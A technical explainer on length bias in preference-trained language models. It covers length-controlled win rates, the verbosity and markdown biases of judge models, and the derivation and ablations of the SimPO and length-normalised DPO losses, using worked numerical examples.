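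The baseline's length also matters. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers a little over half as long as the baseline's, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2% after the adjustment. The higher figure is a prediction about longer answers that the model did not write, and someone who chooses the model to use as it is will get the short ones.

The formula works poorly for a model whose answers are longer than the baseline's by nearly the same amount on every prompt. The standard deviation s is then small and the tanh is close to 1 for every prompt, so the data cannot separate the effect of length from the strength of the model. The fitting procedure also penalises large values of φ, so it tends to attribute the advantage to the model's strength and leave the controlled win rate too close to the raw one.

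Dubois and colleagues added that penalty to make cheating harder. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters so that the regression would attribute the losses to their length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the controlled win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, although the raw win rate was only 3.7%. A simpler correction, which averages the win rate on prompts where the model wrote more and the win rate on prompts where it wrote less, was much easier to cheat. The same trick raised it by 40.8 points.

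### Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and style control

Arena-Hard-Auto, usually called Arena-Hard, consists of 500 difficult prompts that Li and colleagues selected from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. In the original version, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one by an early GPT-4 model, showing the pair in both orders, and rates its preference on a five-point scale. The default score is not adjusted for length. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B for more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5.

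Arena-Hard also has an optional adjustment, called style control, which adds differences in length and in the use of markdown headers, bold text and lists to the regression that produces the scores. With style control, asking Llama for detail lowered its score slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8. A paper that reports Arena-Hard results should therefore state which version it used.

MT-Bench has 160 prompts, in 80 two-turn conversations. A judge usually grades each answer on its own, and the model's score is the average grade, with no adjustment for length. The benchmark also distinguishes poorly between good models: among the 20 leading models, only 22.6% of pairs had confidence intervals that did not overlap, compared with 87.4% on Arena-Hard and 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with length control. A small difference in MT-Bench scores between models trained with two preference losses is therefore weak evidence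 that one loss is better.

Style control began in August 2024 as a way to adjust the human votes on Chatbot Arena. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang divide the difference in length by the total length of both answers. This gives 0.33 for the worked pair, and also for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens. Length had the largest effect of the style features they tested. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. They warn that their analysis is observational. Explaining the reasoning behind an answer, for example, can make it both longer and better.

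Evaluators have since extended the method to other features. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to the controls for Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking from September 2025 that is based on users' choices and adjusts for length, markdown and the time an answer takes to load.

### How judge models respond to length

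Early model judges favoured longer answers more than people did. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's choices on pairs from HH with the human labels. GPT-4 mostly agreed with the humans when they had preferred the longer answer, but much less often when they had preferred the shorter one. Their measure of bias, based on this gap, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

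More recent judges differ in their biases. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The table also gives a formatting score, calculated the same way from pairs with the same content, one answer in markdown and the other in plain prose. Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length to test whether the judges recognised missing content.

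| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges favoured the longer answers, GPT-4o was almost neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter ones. With only 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's result may be due to chance. All five judges preferred the complete answers to the truncated ones, in 88% to 100% of pairs. A judge can therefore favour filler and still penalise missing content, and a correction for length alone cannot separate the two effects.

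Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose the markdown version 53% of the time, but the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. AlpacaEval's length control does not adjust for formatting.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) seems to contradict Soumik's results. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench pairs and found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21, so a different choice of models cannot explain the discrepancy, but the type of test might. Norman and colleagues used ordinary model answers, in which extra length is sometimes useful and sometimes filler, and the judges' reactions to the two may cancel out.

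The newest judge models seem to penalise filler. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. They padded the clearer answer with redundant sentences and told the judges to ignore length. Five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then chose it 10 to 19 percentage points less often, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 9 points more often. The newer models' lower preference for the padded answer may be partly justified, because padding reduces the clarity that made the answer better.

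Changing the judge can therefore reverse the direction of the length adjustment. If a judge penalises length, φ is negative, and a verbose model's controlled win rate will be higher than its raw win rate. Published AlpacaEval 2 scores come from GPT-4 Turbo, so scores from a newer judge are not comparable with them.

### A minimum report for a trained model

A report on a preference-trained model should give its raw win rate, its length-controlled win rate, its mean answer length and its score on a task with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or code with unit tests. It should give the same four figures for the SFT model that training started from, and name the judge and the baseline.

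If the raw win rate and mean length rise but the length-controlled win rate does not, length exploitation is the likely explanation. The checkable task then helps show whether the extra text improved the answers. It also covers failures that no win rate would reveal, since *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that judge models' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures. If both win rates rise while the checkable score falls, the model may have learned to write answers that the judge rates more highly but that are less accurate.

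With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% can be as large as 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point lead for one loss over another could easily be due to the choice of prompts.

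## Averaging log-probability over tokens without a reference model (SimPO)

*RainbowPO* (2024) lists three differences between SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) and DPO. SimPO has no reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its length, and subtracts a constant from the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. RRHF, a ranking loss from 2023, already used averaged log-probabilities, although *AlphaPO* (2025) credits ORPO with introducing length normalisation.

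### Building the loss

Without its reference model, the DPO loss would compare the worked pair's summed log-probabilities, −180 for the chosen response and −110 for the rejected one. At β = 0.1 the logit would be −7 and the loss 7.0. To close the gap only by making the chosen response more likely, training would have to raise that response's typical token probability from 0.41 to 0.58.

If the shorter response were the chosen one, the same sums would give a logit of +7 and a loss of 0.001, so training on the pair would barely change the model. A model trained on summed log-probabilities without a reference model therefore learns mainly from pairs whose chosen response is longer, and these pairs train it to make long responses more probable.

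SimPO removes this imbalance by dividing each sum by the number of tokens. Its implicit reward is

r_SimPO(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π_θ(y | x)

and the loss, with the target margin γ subtracted inside the logistic function, is

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ )

The table follows the worked pair through the steps, with β = 2 and γ = 1.

| | Chosen (y_w) | Rejected (y_l) | Difference |
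|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −180 | −110 | −70 |
| Divided by length | −0.9 | −1.1 | +0.2 |
| Multiplied by β | −1.8 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| After subtracting γ | | | −0.6 |

The logit is −0.6, so the loss is −log σ(−0.6), or about 1.04. Without γ it would be 0.51. The logit reaches zero when the average log-probabilities differ by γ/β, here 0.5. At that point the geometric mean of the chosen response's token probabilities is 1.65 times that of the rejected response, whereas in the worked pair the ratio is only 1.22. The loss keeps falling beyond the target margin. Both β and γ need tuning, but β is usually around 2, much larger than in DPO, because an average log-probability is much smaller in magnitude than a sum.

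In DPO every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, but in SimPO the starting loss varies from pair to pair. The worked pair, with starting averages of −0.95 and −1.05, begins at a loss of 1.17, and a pair that the SFT model already ranks correctly by a wide margin begins much lower.

SimPO subtracts a constant γ where DPO subtracts a term that depends on the reference model, β(log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)). *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, one that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, but such a model does not produce a positive constant. With a vocabulary of V tokens, it gives a response the log-probability −|y| log V, so the difference between two responses depends on their lengths. If the log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, both responses get −log V and the difference is zero. The proof obtains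 a positive constant by assuming that chosen and rejected responses come from separate parts of the vocabulary, which real responses do not. It is safer to treat γ as a separate design choice.

Dropping the reference model also saves time and memory. On eight H100 GPUs, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation that does not compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance.

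### The gradient and the weight of each token

Write z for the logit. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and γ is a constant, so the chain rule gives

∇L_SimPO = −β · σ(−z) · [ (1/|y_w|) ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − (1/|y_l|) ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

The factor σ(−z), which is 0.65 for the worked pair, weights the pair's gradient as the corresponding factor does in DPO. It still contains γ, so a larger target margin lets correctly ranked pairs keep a substantial weight for longer.

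Each log π_θ(y | x) is a sum over tokens, so each token has weight β/|y|, apart from the common factor σ(−z). This weight is 2/200 = 0.01 in the chosen response and 2/100 = 0.02 in the rejected one, which is half as long. The weights sum to 2 for each response. In DPO at β = 0.1, each token has weight 0.1, and the weights sum to 20 for the chosen response and 10 for the rejected one.

Doubling both lengths, which cut the DPO loss from 0.20 to 0.05, leaves the SimPO loss at 1.04. But averaging also gives the part that makes a response better or worse less weight when the response is longer. A wrong digit in a 400-token solution has a quarter of the weight it would have in a 100-token solution.

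Dividing by length does not prevent likelihood displacement. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, explain why SimPO can lower the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. They write the gradient of a log-probability as ∇p/p and argue that it becomes very large as the rejected response's p approaches zero. The rejected response's probability then falls much faster than the chosen one's rises, and since the two responses often share tokens, the chosen one's probability falls too.

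The effect is smaller than this argument implies, because ∇p shrinks together with p. In a softmax output layer, the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. The imbalance is therefore bounded, but it remains: before the weights above are applied, a rejected token with probability 0.01 gets a downward push of 0.99, while a chosen token with probability 0.9 gets an upward push of only 0.1. SimPER, the loss that Xiao and colleagues propose, uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of its logarithm, so the push on a rejected response fades as the response becomes improbable. In their comparison on Mistral 7B, the chosen responses lost less likelihood under SimPER than under any SimPO setting they tried.

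### The argument from generation

Meng and colleagues justify the averaged score by how models produce text. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Generation approximately follows average log-likelihood (another name for the average log-probability per token).
2. DPO's implicit reward does not, so it can favour the chosen response in a pair while the average favours the rejected one.
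3. Training should therefore use the average, since a mismatch between training and generation may harm performance.

The first premise is true of some procedures. Beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel, often ranks them by average log-probability, and so do many multiple-choice tests. Chatbots, however, usually sample one token at a time. At temperature 1, the probability of sampling a response is π_θ(y | x), the exponential of the summed log-probability, and nothing in the process divides by length. In the worked pair, the policy is more than 10^30 times as likely to write this particular rejected response as this particular chosen one, although the average favours the chosen one. (Both are far too improbable ever to turn up in practice.)

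Other common decoding settings do not support the premise either. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution over the next token, again without regard to length. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, but Malladi (2024) points out in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* that this does not in general find the most likely sequence. Meng and colleagues sampled their AlpacaEval 2 answers at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9 and used greedy decoding for Arena-Hard.

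The aim of matching sampling gives some reason to drop the reference model, which plays no part in generation, but no reason to divide by length. The summed log-probability would match sampling better than the average, yet it did much worse in Meng and colleagues' experiments. The reason to divide by length is the sum's length bias.

There is good evidence for the second premise. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its implicit reward, the rejected response had the higher average log-likelihood. A small change to the worked pair shows how this happens. Suppose the chosen response had started at a mean log-probability of −1.25 per token and risen to −1.20, with the rejected response as before. The chosen response's log-ratio is still +10 and the DPO loss is still 0.20, but its average is now below the rejected response's −1.10. The SimPO loss for this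 pair is 1.46.

Such pairs may not count as failures, because DPO isn't meant to make every chosen response more probable than the rejected one. Its optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so a response with a higher reward can remain less probable if its reference probability was low enough. SimPO's reward ranks every pair the same way as average log-likelihood, but only because it is average log-likelihood multiplied by β. A fairer test is whether each method's implicit reward agrees with the labels on held-out pairs, and SimPO did better than DPO on that test.

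SimPO's higher win rates cannot confirm the conclusion, because SimPO changes three things about DPO at once. Removing these changes one at a time is more informative.

### What happened without normalisation

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO without the division by length and, separately, without the target margin, in two set-ups. Mistral-Base starts from an SFT model that they trained and uses existing preference pairs. Mistral-Instruct starts from a released chat model and uses pairs of that model's answers. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent.

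| | Mistral-Base, controlled | Mistral-Base, raw | Mistral-Instruct, controlled | Mistral-Instruct, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 34.8 |
| Without normalisation | 11.9 | 13.2 | 19.1 | 19.7 |
| With γ = 0 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 30.9 | 34.2 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 26.8 | 24.9 |

Removing normalisation lowered the length-controlled win rate by 9.6 and 13.0 points, far more than sampling error could explain, and left both models below DPO. Arena-Hard scores also fell, from 16.6 to 9.4 and from 21.0 to 16.3. Removing the target margin had a smaller effect, especially on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues found that the models without normalisation produced long, repetitive text.

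They also measured the chosen response's lead over the rejected one in average log-likelihood, across training pairs with different length gaps. With normalisation, the lead was positive whether the chosen response was longer or shorter. Without it, the lead was negative when the chosen response was shorter. This is because the unnormalised loss uses summed log-probability, which already ranks most pairs with a shorter chosen response correctly. These pairs therefore contribute little to the gradient, while pairs with a longer chosen response push up the probability of long text.

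Longer answers alone do not explain the lower scores. Removing normalisation made Mistral-Base's AlpacaEval 2 answers 26% longer, as expected. It made Mistral-Instruct's answers 6% shorter, yet that model's length-controlled win rate fell the most. On Arena-Hard, though, its answers got 26% longer.

### A smaller effect in later experiments

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the ablation. It reports a controlled win rate of 30.5% for SimPO without normalisation on Mistral-Instruct, where Meng and colleagues found 19.1%. The paper introduces RMiPO, a variant of SimPO that sets γ separately for each pair.

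The 30.5% figure is probably older than the paper. All twelve win rates that Liao and colleagues give for DPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO in this comparison match, to the decimal, those that Wu and colleagues published in 2024. Liao and colleagues' DPO results also suggest that the comparison's numbers came from a different source than their main results. DPO has no length normalisation to remove, so its score should be the same in both tables, but on Mistral-Instruct it is 26.8% in the main results and 20.3% in the comparison without normalisation. The 30.5% is therefore best treated as a single result from 2024 and compared with Wu and colleagues' own result for normalised SimPO, 30.2%.

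Wu and colleagues ran SimPO both ways on four set-ups. In the third, a stronger reward model had labelled the pairs.

| | Controlled, normalised | Controlled, not normalised | Raw, normalised | Raw, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 30.2 | 30.5 | 32.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 43.8 | 42.4 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger labels | 55.6 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 52.6 |
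| Gemma-2-Instruct | 72.4 | 71.2 | 65.0 | 69.9 |

Without normalisation, the raw win rate rose by 2.4 to 6.1 points in all four cases, while the controlled win rate stayed about the same or fell. This would be expected if the answers grew longer without getting better, though the comparison does not include their lengths. The evidence suggests that normalisation curbs length exploitation, but a model trained without it may not break down as Meng and colleagues' models did.

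The choice of β may explain the difference. Meng and colleagues searched only 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. If they kept β = 2.5 when they removed the length normalisation, the worked pair would have had a logit of about −175. At that scale, σ(−z) is practically 1 for every pair that the sum ranks wrongly and practically 0 for almost every other pair, so most pairs with a shorter chosen response contribute almost no gradient from the start. They searched β between 0.01 and 0.1 for CPO, which also uses summed log-probabilities without a reference model but adds an SFT term. CPO reached a controlled win rate of 23.8% on Mistral-Instruct, better than SimPO without normalisation. Neither paper gives β where it describes its ablation, so this explanation is a conjecture.

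The experiments also differed in other ways. Wu and colleagues had to rerun SimPO because the underlying models had been updated, and they searched a wider range of β for the normalised version. Their DPO score on Mistral-Instruct was 6.5 points below Meng and colleagues', so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable, and the differences within each paper are more reliable.

Liao and colleagues add new evidence from their own method, RMiPO. Without normalisation, its controlled win rate fell from 38.1% to 33.7% on Mistral-Instruct and from 49.1% to 44.4% on Llama-3-Instruct. These drops of four or five points are within the range of Wu and colleagues' results. Normalisation seems worth using in a loss function without a reference model, but the 13-point effect is probably not typical of a well-tuned run.

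### Average log-likelihood and the length of answers

Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between average log-likelihood and response length on held-out responses. It was 0.34 for SimPO, similar for the SFT model, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation. DPO's intermediate value is consistent with its reference model removing only part of the effect of length.

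These correlations describe how a model scores existing text, and Meng and colleagues warn that they do not fully reflect the length of the text it generates. Despite its lower correlation, SimPO produced AlpacaEval 2 answers that were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three of four set-ups, and 3% shorter in the fourth, Llama-3-Instruct. On Mistral-Base, SimPO's answers were about twice as long as the SFT model's. Some of that extra length may have been useful, since the SFT model's answers were short and rarely won, but dividing by length does not hold answer length constant.

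The paper describes SimPO's length exploitation as minimal, on the grounds that its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. On Mistral-Instruct, however, the raw rate is higher, at 34.8% against 32.1%. The comparison is also a weak test, because the length-controlled rate tends to exceed the raw one for any model whose answers are shorter than the baseline's, even if training has made them much longer.

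Averaging has its own weakness, because predictable tokens raise the average. In the worked pair, appending 100 tokens with a mean log-probability of −0.3 to the rejected response would raise its average from −1.1 to −0.7, above the chosen response's −0.9. Boilerplate and repetition are predictable enough to have this effect. SimPO trains on fixed responses, so the policy cannot increase its reward by padding them, but the example shows that dividing by length does not make a score neutral towards length.

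Length normalisation also doesn't stop a model from learning to write less from its preference pairs. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the SimPO loss to reasoning models that abandon promising ideas too early. They find the point where a model switches to another approach, make it continue with the first one, and use the continuation as the chosen response if it reaches the correct answer. The rejected response is what the model originally wrote from that point. Across four models, average token use fell by 19% to 35%, and average accuracy rose by 2 to 4 percentage points.

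### Deriving the average from biased labels

Malladi offers a different justification for dividing by length. Many preference labels come from language models, which tend to favour longer responses. She supposes that the labelling model's reward grows in proportion to length:

r_LM(x, y) = |y| · r*(x, y)

Here r* is the quality per token that training should maximise. Setting r* equal to log π(y | x) / |y| and inserting the difference in r* between the two responses into the logistic function leads to the SimPO loss without β and γ.

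She calls the derivation "hand-wavy" and says that she worked backwards from the result. The weak step is the last one. Bradley-Terry is supposed to describe how the labels arose, and by assumption they arose from r_LM. If the logistic function contains the difference in r_LM instead, the lengths cancel:

|y_w| · r*(x, y_w) − |y_l| · r*(x, y_l) = log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)

This is the summed score that SimPO avoids. Deriving the averaged score requires assuming that the labels follow r*, but then they have no length bias to correct. Malladi acknowledges that there is no reason to believe r* obeys Bradley-Terry.

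The essay is more useful as an interpretation. It connects the averaged score to reinforcement learning methods that maximise average reward per step, which suit tasks with no natural end. It also suggests that a loss can be adapted to a known bias in the labels. If so, the case for normalisation would depend on the data, and would be weaker for pairs labelled by a reward model that penalises length, as some recent ones do.

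### SimPO and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

DPO follows from an objective with a KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, look for a similar foundation for SimPO in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied:

maximise E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π(· | x))

The entropy H is the average of −log π(y | x) over the policy's own responses, and α controls its weight. The steps are the same as for DPO. The optimal policy is π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x), where Z(x) is again the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

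r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + α log Z(x)

In the Bradley-Terry difference the Z(x) terms cancel, which leaves α log π(y_w | x) − α log π(y_l | x).

The resulting loss needs no reference model, but it compares summed log-probabilities. Çağatan and Akgün add the division by length and the target margin afterwards, and say that neither follows from the derivation. Dividing α by each response's length would invalidate the derivation, for the same reason as in DPO. The theory supports the version with sums, which did badly in Meng and colleagues' ablation.

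Malladi notes that under the entropy objective, Z(x) may not exist unless something limits the length of responses or makes the reward fall as they get longer. The risk is greater than in DPO, where the reference model's probabilities keep the sum finite as long as the reward is bounded. Without a reference model, every possible string has equal weight before the reward is applied. If all rewards were zero and responses had at most 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the optimal policy would choose uniformly among all such strings, more than 99.99% of which have the full 200 tokens.

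Çağatan and Akgün then tested the objective online, with the policy generating new responses throughout training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from TL;DR. A separate reward model scored each summary. They added an entropy bonus of −(β/|y|) log π_θ(y | x), divided by length so that the policy could not increase it by writing more. For comparison, they trained the same models with a KL penalty. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against human-written ones.

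At a learning rate of 10^−6, the runs with the entropy bonus soon overoptimised at all three model sizes, meaning that the reward model's scores kept rising while the summaries got worse. Training with the KL penalty was stable at that rate. At 10^−7, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and improved on its SFT model, but it did equally well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion model overoptimised at 10^−7 and even at half that rate, and never beat its SFT model. The 6.9-billion model was stable at 10^−7.

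The entropy bonus may have contributed to the failures, since it shrank during stable runs and grew during those that overoptimised. When the researchers reversed its sign, so that it penalised variety, the 1-billion-parameter model became stable at 10^−6, but no setting produced stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They argue that a KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model and so pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus grows as the policy's responses become less probable and so rewards further drift. Each configuration had only one run, on a single task, so the odd behaviour of the middle-sized model could be due to chance.

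SimPO itself trains on a fixed set of responses, which may be why it avoids this instability. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and the target margin together partly substitute for the reference model. In a DPO run with the 1-billion-parameter model, they found that the reference model's log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed within a narrow range, so a constant might replace that gap. But they plotted averages over batches, and individual pairs can vary far more (the gap in the worked pair is −85).

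Meng and colleagues report that models trained with SimPO stayed reasonably close to their starting models without a KL penalty, which they attribute partly to a small learning rate and varied data. They also warn that, in principle, the loss could keep falling while the model degenerates, because it has no term that penalises distance from the starting model.

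## Averaging over tokens while keeping a reference model (length-normalised DPO)

SimPO averages over tokens and drops the reference model at the same time. Length-normalised DPO, or LN-DPO, only averages. It keeps DPO's comparison with the reference model, but divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in that response:

L_LN-DPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − (β/|y_l|) log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

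Results reported for "DPO" may come from this loss. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, call the averaged version "DPO" throughout their experiments, citing the comparison by Ahrabian and colleagues that introduced the name LN-DPO.

The table follows the worked pair through the steps with β = 5.

| | Chosen (y_w) | Rejected (y_l) | Difference |
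|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | +10 | −5 | 15 |
| Divided by length | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Multiplied by β | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

The logit is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47, compared with 1.5 and 0.20 for DPO at β = 0.1. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69, as in DPO. Doubling both lengths leaves the loss at 0.47, as in SimPO. Each token has a weight of 5/200 = 0.025 in the chosen response and 5/100 = 0.05 in the rejected one, so the weights in each response add up to 5.

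The logit can also be written as 5 · (0.2 − 0.1), where 0.2 is the chosen response's lead in average log-probability under the policy and 0.1 is its lead under the reference model. LN-DPO is therefore SimPO with a separate target margin for each pair, equal to β times the chosen response's lead under the reference model. If the reference model ranks a pair incorrectly, the target margin is negative, and the policy can reach a low loss by improving on the reference model without ranking the pair correctly.

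The choice of reference model may not matter much. Wu and Echarghaoui trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model against each of seven reference models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They concluded that the choice had little effect on how well the trained model ranked held-out pairs, and that the reference model serves mainly as a check on coherence. They used only 5,000 training pairs per run and did not evaluate generated answers.

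### Converting β between sums and averages

As in SimPO, β has to be larger than in DPO. If both responses have L tokens, a summed loss with β and an averaged loss with β′ give the same logit when

β′ = β · L

The summed β that corresponds to β′ = 5 therefore depends on the length of the responses.

| Tokens in each response | Summed β equivalent to β′ = 5 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.025 |
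| 500 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 |

For responses longer than 50 tokens, a β of 5 in length-normalised DPO is a weaker constraint than the usual 0.1 in standard DPO, even though the value is much larger.

In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 when they switched their loss from sums to averages. Their training responses averaged about 360 tokens, and multiplying the old β by that length gives 1.8.

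When the chosen and rejected responses differ in length, no single conversion of β makes LN-DPO equivalent to DPO. LN-DPO then behaves like DPO with a separate β for each response, here 0.025 for the chosen one and 0.05 for the rejected one. The two losses can also rank the responses differently. If the policy had raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 0.03 per token and that of the rejected response by 0.04, the log-ratios would be +6 and +4. DPO would then score the chosen response higher, but LN-DPO would score it lower.

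In their theoretical analysis in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) match the two coefficients at the mean response length. They warn that matching the numbers does not make the KL regularisation equally strong.

Using a summed β without converting it can ruin a run. At β = 0.1, the LN-DPO logit for the worked pair would be 0.01. To reach DPO's logit of 1.5, the gap between the average log-ratios would have to grow from 0.1 to 15, which would mean making the rejected response's tokens about a million times less probable. Long before that, the model would probably have stopped writing sensible text. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that SimPO, which also averages, collapsed when trained for three epochs at β = 0.1. (The same paper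 has results for a "Length-normed DPO", but these refer to Park and colleagues' length penalty, a different method.)

### The policy that the averaged loss aims for

When the two responses differ in length, the β log Z(x) terms no longer cancel, so the optimal policy for LN-DPO does not solve DPO's problem of maximising reward with a KL penalty.

It is still possible to work out which policy would minimise the loss. Suppose the labels follow Bradley-Terry with a reward r, and the policy fits the preferences between all responses exactly. The averaged implicit reward must then equal r up to a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

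(β/|y|) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − c(x)

Solving for the policy gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( |y| · (r(x, y) − c(x)) / β )

where c(x) has the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It acts as a threshold: responses with a reward above c(x) become more probable than under the reference model, and the others less probable.

Because the length |y| is now in the exponent, LN-DPO changes the probability of a longer response by a larger factor than that of a shorter one with the same reward, whereas DPO changes both by the same factor. At β = 5, a reward 0.1 above the threshold multiplies the probability of a 100-token response by e², or about 7, and that of a 200-token response by e⁴, or about 55. A reward 0.1 below the threshold divides the probabilities by the same factors. Averaging makes the score independent of length when the change per token is the same,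 but the policy that fits those scores still depends on length. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the formula shows a tendency but does not predict answer length.

The same policy maximises a ratio:

( E[ |y| · r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) / E[ |y| ]

The numerator weights each response's reward by its length, and the denominator is the mean length. LN-DPO therefore optimises a rate per token instead of the total per response used in DPO.

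### Whether the reference model already normalises for length

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call the DPO objective "inherently length-normalized", yet they train all their models with the explicitly normalised loss. Meng and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that the reference model only partly counteracts length bias. Their evidence is that DPO shows an intermediate correlation between average log-likelihood and length. Each view correctly describes a different effect of length.

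Djuhera and colleagues contrast DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, the code combines the losses of all tokens in a batch, and whether it adds or averages them determines how much a long example counts. DPO computes one loss per pair, so it avoids this problem and, in that limited sense, treats pairs of different lengths equally.

The reference model also removes the cost that each extra token adds to a log-probability. But longer responses still contribute more terms to the gradient, and once the policy has moved, the effect of length on the log-ratio depends on which tokens have changed:

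- If training changes all tokens by similar amounts, as in the worked pair, the log-ratio grows in proportion to length. DPO is then not normalised, and dividing by length corrects this.
- If training changes only a few tokens, such as the digits of a wrong result, the length of the remaining text makes no difference to the sum. DPO is then already neutral, and dividing by length introduces a length effect.

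Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, and its log-ratio of +10 comes entirely from 20 of them. Adding 200 tokens that are equally probable under the policy and the reference model would leave the DPO score unchanged but halve the averaged score from 0.05 to 0.025.

Real responses probably fall between these cases. One can check where they fall by plotting the size of the log-ratio against length on held-out pairs during a DPO run. Averaging is appropriate if the size rises in proportion to length, while the sum is the more neutral score if it stays flat.

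### Length-normalised DPO in open models

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, made LN-DPO a common choice. The final models with 8 and 70 billion parameters both used β = 5. The developers said they chose LN-DPO because normalising should help with the length bias common in human and model preferences. They also preferred it to PPO because it was simpler and faster.

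Length-normalised DPO was chosen after a comparison of several algorithms on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, starting from an early SFT model. Each algorithm's score is an average over a set of benchmarks.

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | | | 55.7 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| LN-DPO | 2 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 46.8 |
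| LN-DPO | 5 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 53.4 |
| LN-DPO | 10 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| LN-DPO | 15 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 55.7 |
| LN-DPO | 5 | 1 × 10^−7 | 3 | 56.1 |
| LN-DPO | 5 | 5 × 10^−7 | 1 | 57.3 |

Two SimPO runs scored 51.8 and 52.9, and the better of two PPO runs scored 55.5. *Tulu 3* concludes that only LN-DPO improved on the SFT model.

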